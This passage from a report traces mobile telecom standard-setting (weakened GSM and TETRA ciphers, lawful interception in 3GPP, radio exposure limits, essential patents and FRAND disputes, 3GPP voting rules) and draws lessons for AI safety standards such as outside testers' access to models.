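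Few internet connections had their own encryption in the early 2000s, so an eavesdropper who broke GEA-1 could read all of a customer's traffic on any network that used it. Two other researchers reported serious weaknesses in 2011, and ETSI prohibited GEA-1 in phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues later tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei, and found that all six still supported GEA-1.

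The prohibition had little effect because nobody enforced it. After the researchers reported their findings, GSMA alerted the manufacturers, and the Global Certification Forum, the industry's phone certification scheme, added two tests for the banned cipher. The tests became available in January 2021, more than seven years after the ban. ETSI also decided that future phones should drop the successor cipher, GEA-2, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*. The practical danger had shrunk by then. In a survey of 100 operators that Beierle and colleagues cite, none relied on GEA-1, although 38 prioritized sending data unencrypted.

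Export rules also shaped ETSI's standard for TETRA, a radio system that emergency services and industry use in more than 120 countries. ETSI (2023) acknowledged that it had worked with national security agencies to specify TETRA's security and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that pipelines, railway signalling and electricity grids use TEA1, one of the restricted ciphers.

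### What later generations repaired

In 1999, when GSM networks had been running for seven years, 3GPP's *3G Security; Security Principles and Objectives* listed the security faults of second-generation systems such as GSM, starting with false base stations. Encryption also stopped at the base station, so calls often continued unprotected over microwave links, and operators sent one another encryption keys in readable form. The systems also had no flexible way to improve their security later.

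3G addressed the false base stations by making the network prove its identity to the phone. It also strengthened the encryption, though the same 1999 document required at least one cipher that manufacturers could export worldwide. But a new generation protects people only while their phones are connected to it. 3G came late in Europe, and many phones kept falling back on second-generation networks long afterwards. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom announced a stronger cipher for its GSM network only after documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that American intelligence had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

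Other faults lasted longer. Rupprecht, Dabrowski and colleagues (2017) surveyed security research on the three generations then in use and found problems in all of them. For example, phones could reveal their permanent identity to a false base station. GSM replaced this identity with a temporary one after the first contact, but phones could not send the permanent identity in encrypted form until 5G, more than 25 years after GSM's launch.

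*Infrastructural Insecurity* (ten Oever and Becker, 2023) uses 3GPP's mailing lists and 525 meeting reports to examine how the organization responded to three known weaknesses. 3GPP took a long time to respond to all three. It rejected outright a proposal for forward secrecy, which prevents someone who has stolen a long-term key from using it to decrypt later traffic. British and French companies opposed the proposal, companies from China and other European countries supported it, and US companies were divided.

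Ten Oever and Becker conclude that the opponents were serving their governments' interest in surveillance. This is plausible because British and American secret services had exploited this kind of weakness before. But the meeting reports record companies' arguments rather than their motives, and a company might also oppose a change because of its cost. American companies were on both sides, which suggests that nationality alone did not decide their positions.

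### Wiretapping as a requirement

Lawful interception, in which an operator copies a customer's communications for the authorities under a legal order, was treated very differently. Governments wanted this capability and could compel operators to provide it. A 1994 US law requires operators to build their networks so that the police can carry out authorised wiretaps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

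The European Union followed with the *Council Resolution of 17 January 1995 on the lawful interception of telecommunications*. Member governments approved it in writing, without consulting the European Parliament or national parliaments, and published it only in November 1996. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, says the resolution adopted requirements that the FBI had developed. By September 1995 the Dutch delegation had circulated a *Draft letter to international telecommunications standardization bodies* (1995) about interception. ETSI's *Lawful Interception* still cites the resolution as the basis for its work.

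In 1999, 3GPP listed GSM's faults, one of which was that its designers had treated interception as an afterthought. A dedicated subgroup now writes the interception specifications, which cover every generation from 2G to 5G. *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (Rizzo, 2022) describes how an agency serves a warrant on the operator, whose administrative system then sends the target's identity to the relevant parts of the network. Those parts copy the target's communications and pass them to a delivery system, which converts them to an agreed format and sends them to the agency. National law determines which of these functions an operator has to use.

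Sixteen people attended one of the subgroup's meetings, held in New Orleans (3GPP, 2007). Five represented government bodies, including the British Home Office and Germany's domestic intelligence service, and a sixth, a consultant, presented papers for the FBI. The other ten came from operators and manufacturers. Nobody attended for a consumer or privacy organisation. The minutes mention a draft internet security standard as a possible problem because it would have allowed end-to-end encryption, which keeps the operator from reading the traffic it carries.

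Police bodies still help draft the requirements. German police authorities and the Swiss telecom regulator proposed revisions in 3GPP's *TS 33.126 cleanup and supplementation* (2024). That text includes a requirement that nobody without authorisation should be able to detect an interception. This protects investigations, but also means customers cannot find out whether someone is abusing the system. 3GPP began drafting its *Study on Lawful Interception for 6G* (2026) before it had a 6G standard.

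Countries that did not help set the standards receive these interception functions too. Becker, ten Oever and Nanni (2022), in *The standardisation of lawful interception technologies in the 3GPP*, found that European and North American governments and their consultants set the interception standards for 5G, which manufacturers and operators then implemented worldwide. Their 2024 paper, *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition*, reports that the Chinese government did not take part in this work, despite Western fears of Chinese surveillance through 5G equipment.

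Unauthorized people can also exploit an interception system. Nextgov/FCW reported that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecom companies and breached the interception systems of several. In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attributed the campaign to hackers affiliated with China, who had copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. The breach does not show that the 3GPP specifications were faulty, since the hackers could have exploited poor security at the companies. But the legal requirement had created systems worth breaking into, and the people under surveillance bore much of the risk.

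### Limits on radio exposure

Phones and base stations expose people to radio waves, but the telecom industry did not set the safety limit for that exposure. 3GPP specifies how strongly a phone may transmit so that the network can receive it without too much interference to others. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body based in Germany, took on the question of how much radio energy a human body can safely absorb. Its members review the research, estimate the exposure at which heating starts to cause harm, and recommend limits well below that level.

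ICNIRP's recommendations are not binding. Many governments have adopted them, while others, including the United States, set their own limits. Technical bodies such as the IEC define how to measure a phone's emissions, and regulators can keep phones that exceed the limit off the market. Manufacturers must therefore meet a safety limit they did not vote on. This arrangement gave industry less opportunity to trade safety against cost than it had in the encryption work, and it gave regulators a number they could check.

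Keeping manufacturers out of ICNIRP removed one source of bias but did not settle who should select the experts. ICNIRP chooses its own members, and critics object that this may favour scientists who already share its views. They also argue that it gives too little weight to studies reporting biological effects without significant heating. ICNIRP answers that these findings are inconsistent and have not established harm to health. Most regulators have accepted this, but they depend heavily on the judgement of a small group that the public did not choose.

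### Harms without a representative

Radio exposure had a body responsible for it, but *Achieving Global AI Governance* (Galmar, 2024) argues that compulsive phone use did not. Galmar worked on 3G phones as a junior engineer from 2003 to 2005, and his job included reading 3GPP's specifications. They covered matters such as keeping a video playing smoothly while a phone switched from a mobile network to an indoor one. He does not recall reading any document that assessed the risks to society, and he did not foresee that a smoother service might make phones harder to put down. He now teaches at a university in Taiwan, where he sees addictive behaviour among students that he says did not exist 15 years ago.

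Galmar considers 3GPP a successful model for spreading a technology worldwide and suggests that its member bodies could lead some technical standardisation for AI. But he warns that copying its approach with little input from civil society could repeat the mistake. Research on standard-setting supports his point about participation. In *5G and the notion of network ideology*, ten Oever (2021) reviews this research and reports that most of it finds little or no place for users or civil society unless their involvement directly serves the industry.

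Galmar's evidence about addiction is thinner. It consists of one engineer's memory and one teacher's observations, and neither shows that 3GPP's specifications caused the problem. Galmar himself says that the mobile industry shares responsibility with governments, civil society and service providers.

A radio specification also probably could not have done much. A base station handles a video call to a relative and an endless feed of short clips in much the same way, and the companies that design the feed do not need 3GPP's approval. Slowing the network to discourage overuse would have hurt everyone who relied on it. Rules for apps, or for the sale of phones to children, would have been more targeted. Civil society delegates at 3GPP might have warned of the problem earlier, but a regulator or another standards body would have had to act on the warning.

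## Patents and the shift of power to manufacturers, 1988 to 2026

European operators designed GSM and promised in 1987 to buy it, but manufacturers owned most of the inventions it used. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years, so a company that followed the GSM standard exactly could still infringe a patent. The operators tried to remove this risk through their purchasing contracts, but one manufacturer refused their terms. By the time the industry designed 3G, manufacturers were leading the work.

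### What makes a patent essential

A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can make a product that follows the standard without using the patented invention. Under ETSI's definition, quoted in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011), this depends only on whether an alternative is technically possible. A patent is therefore not essential if another method would also comply, even if that method would cost twice as much.

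An essential patent becomes more valuable once a standards body adopts the standard. Suppose a patented radio technique saves $1 per phone over the next best technique. While the committee is still choosing, the owner can't charge much more than $1, because the committee would pick the alternative. Once manufacturers have designed their chips around the technique, switching might cost them $10 per phone, and the owner can demand almost that much. Economists call this hold-up. The usual safeguard is a FRAND commitment, in which the owner promises to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

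### The operators' contracts and Motorola's refusal

Patents had caused little trouble under the old telephone monopolies. *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (Iversen, 2001) explains that each operator wrote its specifications, passed them to a favoured domestic manufacturer and expected it to deal with any patents. The GSM operators tried the same approach across Western Europe. When they invited bids in 1988, they required suppliers to license essential patents free of charge within CEPT's member countries and on FRAND terms everywhere else. The operators were the only buyers in the region, so a supplier that refused could not sell there.

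The domestic suppliers thought these terms unfair but at first seemed unwilling to challenge them. Motorola, an American manufacturer with little market share in Europe, had less to lose. It claimed 24 to 30 essential patents, about three times as many as its nearest rival, and it rejected the operators' terms and demanded separate contracts. Rumours spread that Motorola was holding the standard to ransom. Motorola replied that the operators were behaving like a cartel, and some other suppliers tacitly supported it.

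The operators were in a weak position because they had already committed to a launch date. Designing around Motorola's patents would have meant reopening technical decisions that had taken years. Even with their joint purchasing power, the operators could not make Motorola give up its patents.

Motorola instead made deals with individual companies. Tech Insider's *Motorola and Nokia Sign GSM Licensing and Certification Agreement* records one of these, a cross-licence, in which two companies let each other use their patents. Cross-licensing suited companies with patents to exchange. *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization* (Bekkers and West, 2006) reports that the leading GSM manufacturers paid little or nothing in royalties, while estimates for GSM as a whole ran as high as 13%. A newcomer without patents had to pay in cash. *Intellectual property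 rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2002), a study of GSM, is the main source for the view that owning essential patents could be crucial for entering the market.

The royalties did not stop GSM from spreading, and Iversen concludes that they were not prohibitively high. But they could still have made it harder for new manufacturers to enter the market. A 10% royalty might deter few customers yet leave a newcomer struggling to compete with rivals who paid nothing. Patents were probably not the newcomers' only problem, since the established manufacturers had also gained experience with the standard by helping to write it.

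### ETSI's two patent policies

ETSI inherited this dispute when it took over GSM in 1989. In 1993 it adopted a policy that again tried to fix licensing terms in advance. *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment* (Mossoff, 2023) describes three of the policy's requirements. Patent owners had to state their maximum royalty before ETSI adopted a standard. If they gave one licensee clearly better terms, the others could claim them too. Owners also had to promise not to seek injunctions, which are court orders that stop a company from selling infringing products.

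About a dozen members threatened to leave ETSI. Apple, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Philips were among the objectors, and several companies complained to the European Commission that the policy broke competition law. President Bill Clinton and other American officials also lobbied European governments against it. In 1994, ETSI replaced the policy with a FRAND clause that has hardly changed since.

Under the new policy, members must make a reasonable effort to tell ETSI about patents that might be essential. ETSI then asks the owner, who need not be a member, for a written FRAND commitment. The owner may refuse, in which case ETSI looks for a way to avoid the patent. If it can't find one, it stops work on the standard or withdraws it. The policy sets no price, and ETSI's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* describes licence terms as commercial matters for the companies to settle outside ETSI.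 Most formal standards bodies now have similar rules, though the World Wide Web Consortium requires royalty-free licences.

Lawyers still disagree about what ETSI's members agreed to. Mossoff argues that because ETSI removed the ban on injunctions, its FRAND clause cannot imply one. Pocknell and Djavaherian's *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy* draws on other documents from the period and finds that the drafters wanted licences to be available to every user of a standard and royalties to take account of their total burden. Mossoff is persuasive about injunctions. But the members dropped the 1993 terms because they could not agree on them, so the deletion is weak evidence of what they considered a fair price.

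*FRAND* (Sanchez and Verbestel, 2003) summarised members' views for an ETSI working group. Several small companies, including makers of TETRA emergency radios, complained that patent owners insisted on confidentiality agreements before they would negotiate. The small companies therefore could not find out what others paid or tell whether the terms discriminated against them.

### The dispute over 3G

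The American company Qualcomm had developed CDMA, the technique behind WCDMA, for mobile phones and was promoting its own 3G system, CDMA2000. *Standards and intellectual property rights* (Hjelm, 2000) reports that after ETSI chose WCDMA, which Ericsson and Nokia had sponsored, Qualcomm threatened to withhold its patents unless the Europeans made the design compatible with IS-95, Qualcomm's second-generation system.

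Bekkers and West found that Qualcomm had applied for 199 of these 226 patents by 1996, well before the Europeans chose their design, so it had not acquired them by watching ETSI's committees and filing claims on whatever they were about to adopt. ETSI could not force Qualcomm to license them. Ericsson also claimed patents on the technique, so each company could obstruct the other.

ITU helped break the deadlock. It was assembling a set of recommended 3G systems, and its patent rules barred it from recommending a technology whose owner refused to license it. ITU warned that it would exclude both companies' designs unless they resolved their dispute. The warning made the zero payoff in the compatibility game a real prospect for both companies, so ITU did not need to judge the patents or name a price.

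Ericsson and Qualcomm settled in 1999. They licensed patents to each other, and Ericsson bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. The settlement removed the threat to 3G, but WCDMA and CDMA2000 remained separate systems, and the ITU recommended both. Qualcomm could still collect royalties on phones made for WCDMA, the system Ericsson backed.

### From 140 patents to 1,227

Bekkers and West compared the patents that companies had declared essential to GSM and to UMTS, the European 3G system that used WCDMA. They counted each standard's patents six years after its first stable version, so that both had the same time to accumulate them. For UMTS, they started with a 2,427-page ETSI list containing 13,106 declarations for various standards. Companies that had patented an invention in several countries often declared it several times. Removing the duplicates left 1,227 separate patents.

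| | GSM | UMTS |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the standards work | Operators | Manufacturers |
| Patent owners | 23 | 73 |
| Patents declared essential | 140 | 1,227 |
| Estimated total royalty | 0–13% | 20% |

The number of patents grew almost ninefold, and Nokia, Ericsson, Qualcomm and InterDigital together held nearly three-quarters of the UMTS total. InterDigital declared 168 patents even though its annual telecom revenue was below €135 million. It had far less reason than a manufacturer to trade patents for the right to sell phones, and more reason to seek cash.

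The change in leadership had causes besides patents. By the late 1990s, competing private companies had replaced many of the state monopolies that had bought GSM as a bloc, and manufacturers had their own seats at ETSI. Operators still had some influence. Bekkers and West note that Japanese participants, led by the national operator NTT, were particularly important to the success of UMTS.

The figures in the table need some caution. The 73 owners include companies that had declared patents only for GSM, and ETSI's database listed 52 owners for UMTS. The count of 1,227 is probably too low, because six companies claimed to own essential patents without saying how many. The 20% royalty was a consultancy's estimate from 2002. It does not show what companies paid, since they had reportedly not signed many of the licences even four years later.

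A larger uncertainty is how many of the patents were truly essential. Bekkers and West cite a 2005 study by Goodman and Myers that examined one patent from each of 887 groups declared for the two 3G systems and judged only 21% essential. If the same share held for UMTS, about 258 of its patents were essential. That is less than twice the GSM total if every GSM claim was sound, but a reliable comparison would need a similar check of the GSM patents. Doubtful claims still cost manufacturers money, because they must either pay for a licence or risk a lawsuit, which could cost $1 million or more in the United States.

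Companies could also influence which patents became essential. In 2011, Bekkers and colleagues compared patents declared essential for WCDMA with randomly chosen patents from the same period and technical fields. They estimated each invention's technical value by counting the later patents that cited it. Valuable inventions were more likely to be declared essential, but the owner's involvement in the standards work was a stronger predictor.

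One explanation is that engineers in small committees accept one another's patented techniques and expect the same favour in return. But companies that attended the meetings also knew more about the standard, so they may have been better at recognising which of their patents to declare. The study can't fully separate these explanations. In either case, attending the meetings gave a company an advantage over an equally inventive outsider.

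### How royalties stack

Suppose ten companies own essential patents and each charges a manufacturer 2% of the price of a $200 phone. Each company receives $4 per phone, so the manufacturer pays $40, or 20% of the price. If its other costs are $170 per phone, it loses $10 on every phone it sells. A rival with the same other costs that has cross-licensed with all ten companies pays no royalties and earns $30 per phone. A rival that has cross-licensed with seven pays $12 to the other three and earns $18.

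An ETSI member gave the 2003 working group a similar example. If five patent owners each charged 2%, an outsider would pay 10%, while the five could license one another for nothing. Each could offer everyone the same rate and still have a large advantage over the outsider.

Separate owners may also charge more than is good for them as a group, because each keeps all the revenue from raising its own royalty but shares the lost sales with the others. Suppose customers would buy 100,000 phones if there were no royalties, and each dollar of royalties per phone reduces sales by 1,000. A single company that owned every patent would earn the most by charging $50, which would sell licences for 50,000 phones and bring in $2.5 million. Now divide the patents among ten owners. If nine of them charge about $9.09 each, the tenth earns the most by charging about $9.09 too, so no owner can gain by changing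 its royalty alone. The total royalty is then about $91, sales fall to about 9,100 phones, and the owners together earn only about $830,000.

Actual royalties have stayed well below this level, partly because many patent owners also sell phones and have reason to keep phones affordable. The prospect of such high royalties explains why some companies tried to coordinate. In 2002 Nokia proposed limiting total WCDMA royalties to 5%, but the few companies that joined it committed only to "reasonable" terms. Other companies created a patent pool, which licenses many owners' patents through one contract. Bekkers and West found that only seven of the 73 owners had joined it, including only one of the ten largest. A pool is least attractive to owners who expect to earn the most by licensing their patents separately.

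### Courts and governments dispute the price

ETSI does not define a FRAND price, so courts have often had to define one, and they have accepted a wide range. Mossoff cites an American case in which the highest acceptable rate for one set of Motorola patents was thirty times the lowest. In HTC v. Ericsson, the courts accepted an offer from Ericsson of either $2.50 per 4G device or 1% of the device's price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $4.

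Each patent applies only in the country or region that granted it, but manufacturers sell phones worldwide. In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that English judges could set the terms of a worldwide licence and bar a company that refused it from selling infringing products in Britain. A national court can therefore influence what a manufacturer pays in other countries. Injunctions also put pressure on manufacturers. Pocknell and Djavaherian note that the Chinese phone makers Oppo and OnePlus stopped selling phones in Germany in 2022 after Nokia sued.

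In 2023 the European Commission tried to make prices more predictable by proposing a regulation under which an EU office would register essential patents, check a sample of them and help estimate a reasonable total royalty. Patent owners objected, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Disputes continued under the old rules. In March 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo complained to ETSI about Ericsson's licensing. Ericsson (2025) replied that it had made a FRAND offer and complied with ETSI's policy.

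China first gained influence over royalties by developing its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA. Bekkers and West report that it used the prospect of this standard to press for lower rates on the foreign systems. In 2022 the European Union complained to the WTO about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from pursuing cases abroad, and arbitrators largely sided with the EU in 2025. That year the EU brought a second complaint, about Chinese courts setting worldwide royalties without the patent owner's consent. The English courts had claimed a similar power over manufacturers that refused a licence.

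### Did royalties pay for the research?

The main defence of royalties is that they pay for research. Mossoff argues that licensing lets companies recover what they spent on one generation of technology and invest in the next. Licensing can also help newcomers. Samsung and LG entered the phone market with technology licensed from Qualcomm. A company that earns its money from licences wants as many manufacturers as possible, while an established phone maker may prefer fewer competitors.

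Companies that collect royalties have an obvious interest in this argument, and companies that pay royalties have an equally strong interest in tighter limits. Philips used the argument against ETSI's 1993 policy, which it called unfair to companies that had built up patents through research. The history of 3G partly supports the argument. Qualcomm did much of its work before it could know that Europe would use the technique, so the hope of future royalties may well have encouraged that work. Nokia and Ericsson, however, applied for most patents in 1998 and 1999, while they were helping to write the standard. Some of those patents must reflect real development work, but others may have been bargaining chips. None of this evidence shows how high royalties need to be to pay for the research.

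### What could give a similar veto over AI safety

Essential patents have not been prominent in AI safety standards so far. These standards mostly require companies to assess risks, keep records and test their systems, and there are many ways to do each. A patent on one testing method is not essential if another method also satisfies the standard. Patents could matter more if a standard prescribed a particular technique, such as an invisible mark to identify AI-generated images. Every image generator and detector would then have to use the same mark, so the standard would partly be a compatibility standard.

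Motorola's patents gave it power because other companies could not comply with the standard without them. Some resources in AI could give their owners similar power.

Standards bodies that sell their documents can exclude poorer readers. Iversen points out that the price usually covers only part of the cost of producing a standard, and that anyone who buys a copy can use the knowledge in it, subject to any patents. The fee won't stop a large AI company, but it can discourage small firms and civil society groups from checking what a standard requires. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest could require free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

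Testing a large model thoroughly can require a lot of computing power, which a few chip makers and cloud companies supply. These companies could make independent testing expensive, and governments could restrict it through export controls. But a tester can usually switch suppliers or rent capacity for a short time, so the need for computing power more often makes testing expensive than prevents it.

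Some AI safety tests work only if the questions stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them. Whoever holds the questions controls who can run the test and who can check the results. Other experts can write a different test, but it can't replace one that a law or standard specifically requires. Secrecy would also create the problem that small manufacturers described to ETSI, because a company that failed would find it hard to tell whether the tester had treated its competitors the same way.

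**Access to models** is the closest equivalent to an essential patent. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without its developer's permission, and they may need more access than an ordinary customer gets, such as a version without safety filters. A developer could refuse a test it expected its model to fail, or accept only testers it liked. It gives up most of this control if it publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), because anyone with enough computing power can then run the tests.

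Motorola could use its patents to stop other companies from complying with GSM. The GSM operators could not solve this by excluding Motorola, because their other suppliers would still have lacked the right to use its patents. An AI developer can stop outsiders from checking whether it complies with a safety standard, but this veto is easier to overcome. A regulator or large customer can treat a refusal as a failed test and deny the developer a certificate or a contract.

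Developers could promise qualified testers access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, similar to the FRAND promise for patents. ETSI's experience suggests that such a promise would lead to years of argument unless it specified who qualifies, how much access they get and who settles disputes. Developers might resist these details, as patent owners did in 1993. Governments will have more bargaining power if they settle the terms of access before committing to a standard that depends on outside testing. The GSM operators committed first and then had to negotiate with Motorola.

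## How 3GPP makes decisions, and who prevails in it, 1998 to 2026

Europe and Japan both favoured WCDMA for 3G, but if each region wrote its own version, small differences could have kept phones from working abroad. In December 1998, while Ericsson and Qualcomm were still arguing over 3G patents, standards bodies from Europe, Asia and North America founded 3GPP to write one set of specifications together. Its first task was a 3G system that combined WCDMA radio with an updated version of GSM's core network, which sets up connections and keeps track of customers. 3GPP later took over GSM, specified 4G and 5G, and is now working on 6G.

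### Regional partners and company members

The seven regional bodies that make up 3GPP, two of them Japanese, own the copyright in its specifications and set its general policy. Each has one vote in the group that coordinates the work. That group also uses the 71% threshold, so if all seven vote, five (71.4%) can pass a proposal and any three can block it.

The July 2000 edition of the rules, 3GPP's *Third Generation Partnership Project*, already required companies to join through a regional body. A multinational can join several bodies through its subsidiaries. GSMA and the other market representation partners may each send up to three people to the coordinating group, which must consider their views but does not give them a vote.

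A government can get a function into 3GPP's specifications by requiring it in regulations. Under 3GPP's rules, the specifications must then include the function as an option, and the technical groups must not debate whether it belongs there. This helps explain why wiretapping functions got in more easily than forward secrecy, whose supporters had to win over the other companies. A government could add a safety function the same way.

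### From proposal to national standard

3GPP is working on a feature that would let base stations detect drones. A base station already sends out radio waves, and it can pick up their echoes from a flying object, much as radar does. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces this feature and the early work on 6G through the committees up to June 2026.

A new piece of work needs the support of at least four member companies, which are then supposed to help carry it out. They take it to one of three technical specification groups: one for the radio network, one for services and overall architecture, and one for the core network and phones. Other members have until the end of the following month to object.

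Most large features begin with a feasibility study. For drone detection, 3GPP first worked out how to model the radio echoes, and finished that study in June 2025. Engineers then tested whether base stations could keep both missed drones and false alarms to 5% or less. Arrangements with several transmission points passed, but a single point did not. The engineers also considered four levels of detail for what a base station should report to the rest of the network, and chose a processed summary of the echoes over the raw data.

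After the study, the companies write the specifications in three stages. They describe what the service must do, then which parts of the network will do it, and finally the exact messages those parts exchange. Sixteen working groups draft the documents, and the three larger groups approve them at plenary meetings. 3GPP groups the finished features into a numbered release and freezes it, as the GSM committee did with its first phase, so that manufacturers can design chips without worrying that the rules will change. Drone detection was still at the study stage in June 2026, and its report was a draft.

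Finally, the regional bodies publish the frozen specifications as their own standards. For example, ETSI published the 3GPP report TR 21.900 as TR 121 900, *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022). 3GPP urges the regional bodies not to change the technical content and to send it any comments from their public consultations that they could not resolve. Someone who first hears of a feature in such a consultation is therefore too late to influence it much.

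### Consensus and the blocking vote

3GPP has consensus when no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, so a decision does not need unanimity. The chair judges whether the remaining opponents are important enough to prevent consensus, and that judgement probably favours a large manufacturer over a small company or a consumer group.

If talks fail, the chair can call a vote, but this seldom happens on technical questions. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists about 160 ballots between March 2021 and May 2025. Only 17 concerned technical matters, and the rest were elections of chairs and vice-chairs. None of the technical ballots with a listed group took place in the radio groups, which choose the techniques that many essential patents cover. The count may be slightly low, because 3GPP paused formal votes for two meetings of each group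 in 2022 so that companies could regain voting rights they could not earn during the pandemic.

A technical proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, and abstentions don't count as votes cast. If 100 members vote, 30 opponents can defeat a proposal, because the other 70 are one vote short. If 40 of the 100 abstain, the proposal needs 43 of the remaining 60 votes, so 18 opponents can defeat it.

Large companies can cast several votes, because each subsidiary that joins a regional body counts as a separate member. 3GPP capped this in 2023 at 16 votes per corporate group, with no more than eight through any one regional body. Because a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, a group with 16 votes can't block one alone in a 100-vote ballot, but two such groups can. One group can block a proposal alone if no more than 55 votes are cast.

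The chair can also decide the result by choosing which question to put to a vote. When members must choose between designs A and B, the chair puts one of them to a yes-or-no vote first. Suppose 25 members will accept only A, 25 will accept only B, and 50 would take either. Whichever design comes first wins by 75 votes to 25, and the group never votes on the other.

If a few participants still object, a chair can also declare a "working agreement", under which work continues on the majority's approach. Opponents usually have until a week before the next meeting to demand a vote, and the majority then needs 71% to keep the agreement. The 28 agreements numbered 39 to 66 date from April 2021 to December 2024, and 3GPP's list identifies votes on only seven of them, so many opponents apparently don't demand one.

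Companies earn voting rights in each group by attending its meetings, and lose them if they miss three face-to-face meetings in a row. Hayes, writing as chair of the group that maintains the rules, describes this in *Procedures for the New Age* as a way of showing commitment. The fees are modest. ETSI (2025) charged €900 for up to three participations in 3GPP meetings in 2025 and €221,700 for 901 to 1,000, with each delegate at each meeting counting as one participation. A consumer organisation could probably afford to keep a vote in one working group, but it would find it much harder to pay engineers who could follow all 16, and its one vote would rarely decide the outcome.

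The 71% threshold works fairly well for compatibility standards because a deadlock usually hurts the companies that cause it. A manufacturer that blocks a radio design can't sell equipment for the new network until the group agrees on one. Opponents of an AI safety standard, however, may want deadlock. In the safety game described earlier, each developer gained by skipping tests, so developers with 30% of the votes could block a demanding test and keep skipping tests. A safety body that copied 3GPP's voting rule would need outside pressure to make deadlock unattractive, such as a law that imposed a stricter test if members failed to agree.

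### ITU's part in each generation

3GPP writes the specifications for a mobile generation, but ITU decides what it must achieve. ITU published its framework for 6G, which it calls IMT-2030, in November 2023 and expects technology proposals around early 2029. It will then check them against its performance requirements and approve those that qualify. 3GPP's specifications reach ITU through the regional bodies or through companies that belong to both organisations.

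This gives ITU less control than it might seem. Many of the companies that write the specifications also take part in ITU, so they can help set the requirements they will later have to meet. ITU can also approve more than one system, as it did for 3G and again when India proposed its own version of 5G. During the 3G patent dispute, ITU could credibly threaten to leave out both rivals. It would find it much harder to reject a single system that nearly every manufacturer planned to build.

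Governments have more power over radio frequencies, which they coordinate through ITU's conferences and license at home. Ngo and colleagues conclude that access to frequencies seems to constrain 6G more than the need to invent new radio techniques does. 3GPP's performance targets assume 600 MHz of combined bandwidth, and the leading candidate for a new band is around 7 GHz. Operators can't use that band for 6G until their governments allow it.

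### Attendance, chairs and the rise of Huawei

Most research on influence in 3GPP starts with what is easy to count. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) uses data on who attended and who chaired meetings at 3GPP and at two bodies that write Wi-Fi and internet standards. In the latest years covered, Huawei became the first company to have the most attendees at all three. Delegates from Western countries were still a large majority, and China's share of working-group chairs was well below its share of attendance.

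Like other large companies, Huawei held more than its proportional share of chairs. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm also held many of the posts at 3GPP. Experience in standards work was the best predictor of who would become a chair, and Huawei had hired far more people with that experience than any other company, so its share was likely to grow. At 3GPP, working for a European Union company also seemed to improve a delegate's chances.

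3GPP has since tightened its rules on regional balance. A working group has a chair and up to two vice-chairs, and all three can't normally come from companies based in the same region. Two can, but for no more than four years in a row. A company's region depends on where it is headquartered, so an American or Chinese company can't count as European by nominating someone from its European subsidiary.

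The regional balance matters if companies carry their home countries' interests into the meetings. *Power Shifts in International Standardization* (Passalacqua, 2023) assumes that they do. It compares six powers (China, the EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States) across 3G, 4G and 5G, which gives 18 cases. A power counts as a leading standard setter if it does well on at least three of the four measures below. A case at the halfway point counts as neither inside nor outside the leading group.

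| Measure | Halfway point | Full score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of declared essential patents | 14% | 20% | By one estimate, only 30% of declared patents are essential |
| Share of attendance in the radio groups | 12% | 15% | Some delegates contribute little |
| Share of technical proposals | 10% | 20% | Members may reject or rewrite a proposal |
| Chair and vice-chair posts | 3 | 5 | Some groups matter more than others |

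Passalacqua finds that no single condition is enough to secure a leading role. One successful combination is strong innovation, a large information technology industry, and a national standards system in which government and industry work together. The EU had this combination in all three generations, Japan in 3G, and China in 5G. In less than a decade, China and South Korea went from adopting other countries' standards to helping lead, while Japan had lost its leading role by 5G. The EU and the United States remained leaders, alongside more countries than before.

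Passalacqua concludes that a close partnership between government and industry gives a country an advantage over otherwise evenly matched rivals. This is less convincing because the United States was a leader in all three generations with a largely private system. South Korea's role in 5G does not fit any of the combinations either. With only 18 cases, the choice of cut-offs also matters, and the thesis gives two different ones for counting a country fully as a large manufacturer of information technology, 15% of world output in one place and 10% in another.

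A more basic problem is that the four measures record activity, and active companies don't always get their way. Ngo and colleagues counted the documents that companies submitted on each 6G topic, and caution that the totals show companies' interests rather than what 3GPP agreed. Companies can also exert influence by preventing a change, which a count of adopted proposals would miss. Those that opposed forward secrecy, for example, succeeded without adding anything to the specifications.

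Some of the bargaining also happens outside 3GPP. In a 2008 study of 3GPP, the economist Aija Leiponen found that companies contributed more to its specifications when they were connected to other members through outside industry consortia. These consortia let engineers settle their differences before a formal meeting. But well-connected companies may also be more capable to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much the connections help. Overall, the evidence suggests that a few large manufacturers and chip makers have the people and experience to shape most decisions, but that no company or country controls 3GPP.

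### Export controls enter the meeting room

Huawei's prominence became a legal problem for American companies in May 2019, when the United States placed Huawei on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply listed companies with technology covered by export controls. Standards meetings consist largely of rivals exchanging technical information, so American engineers could not be sure what they were allowed to discuss when Huawei was present.

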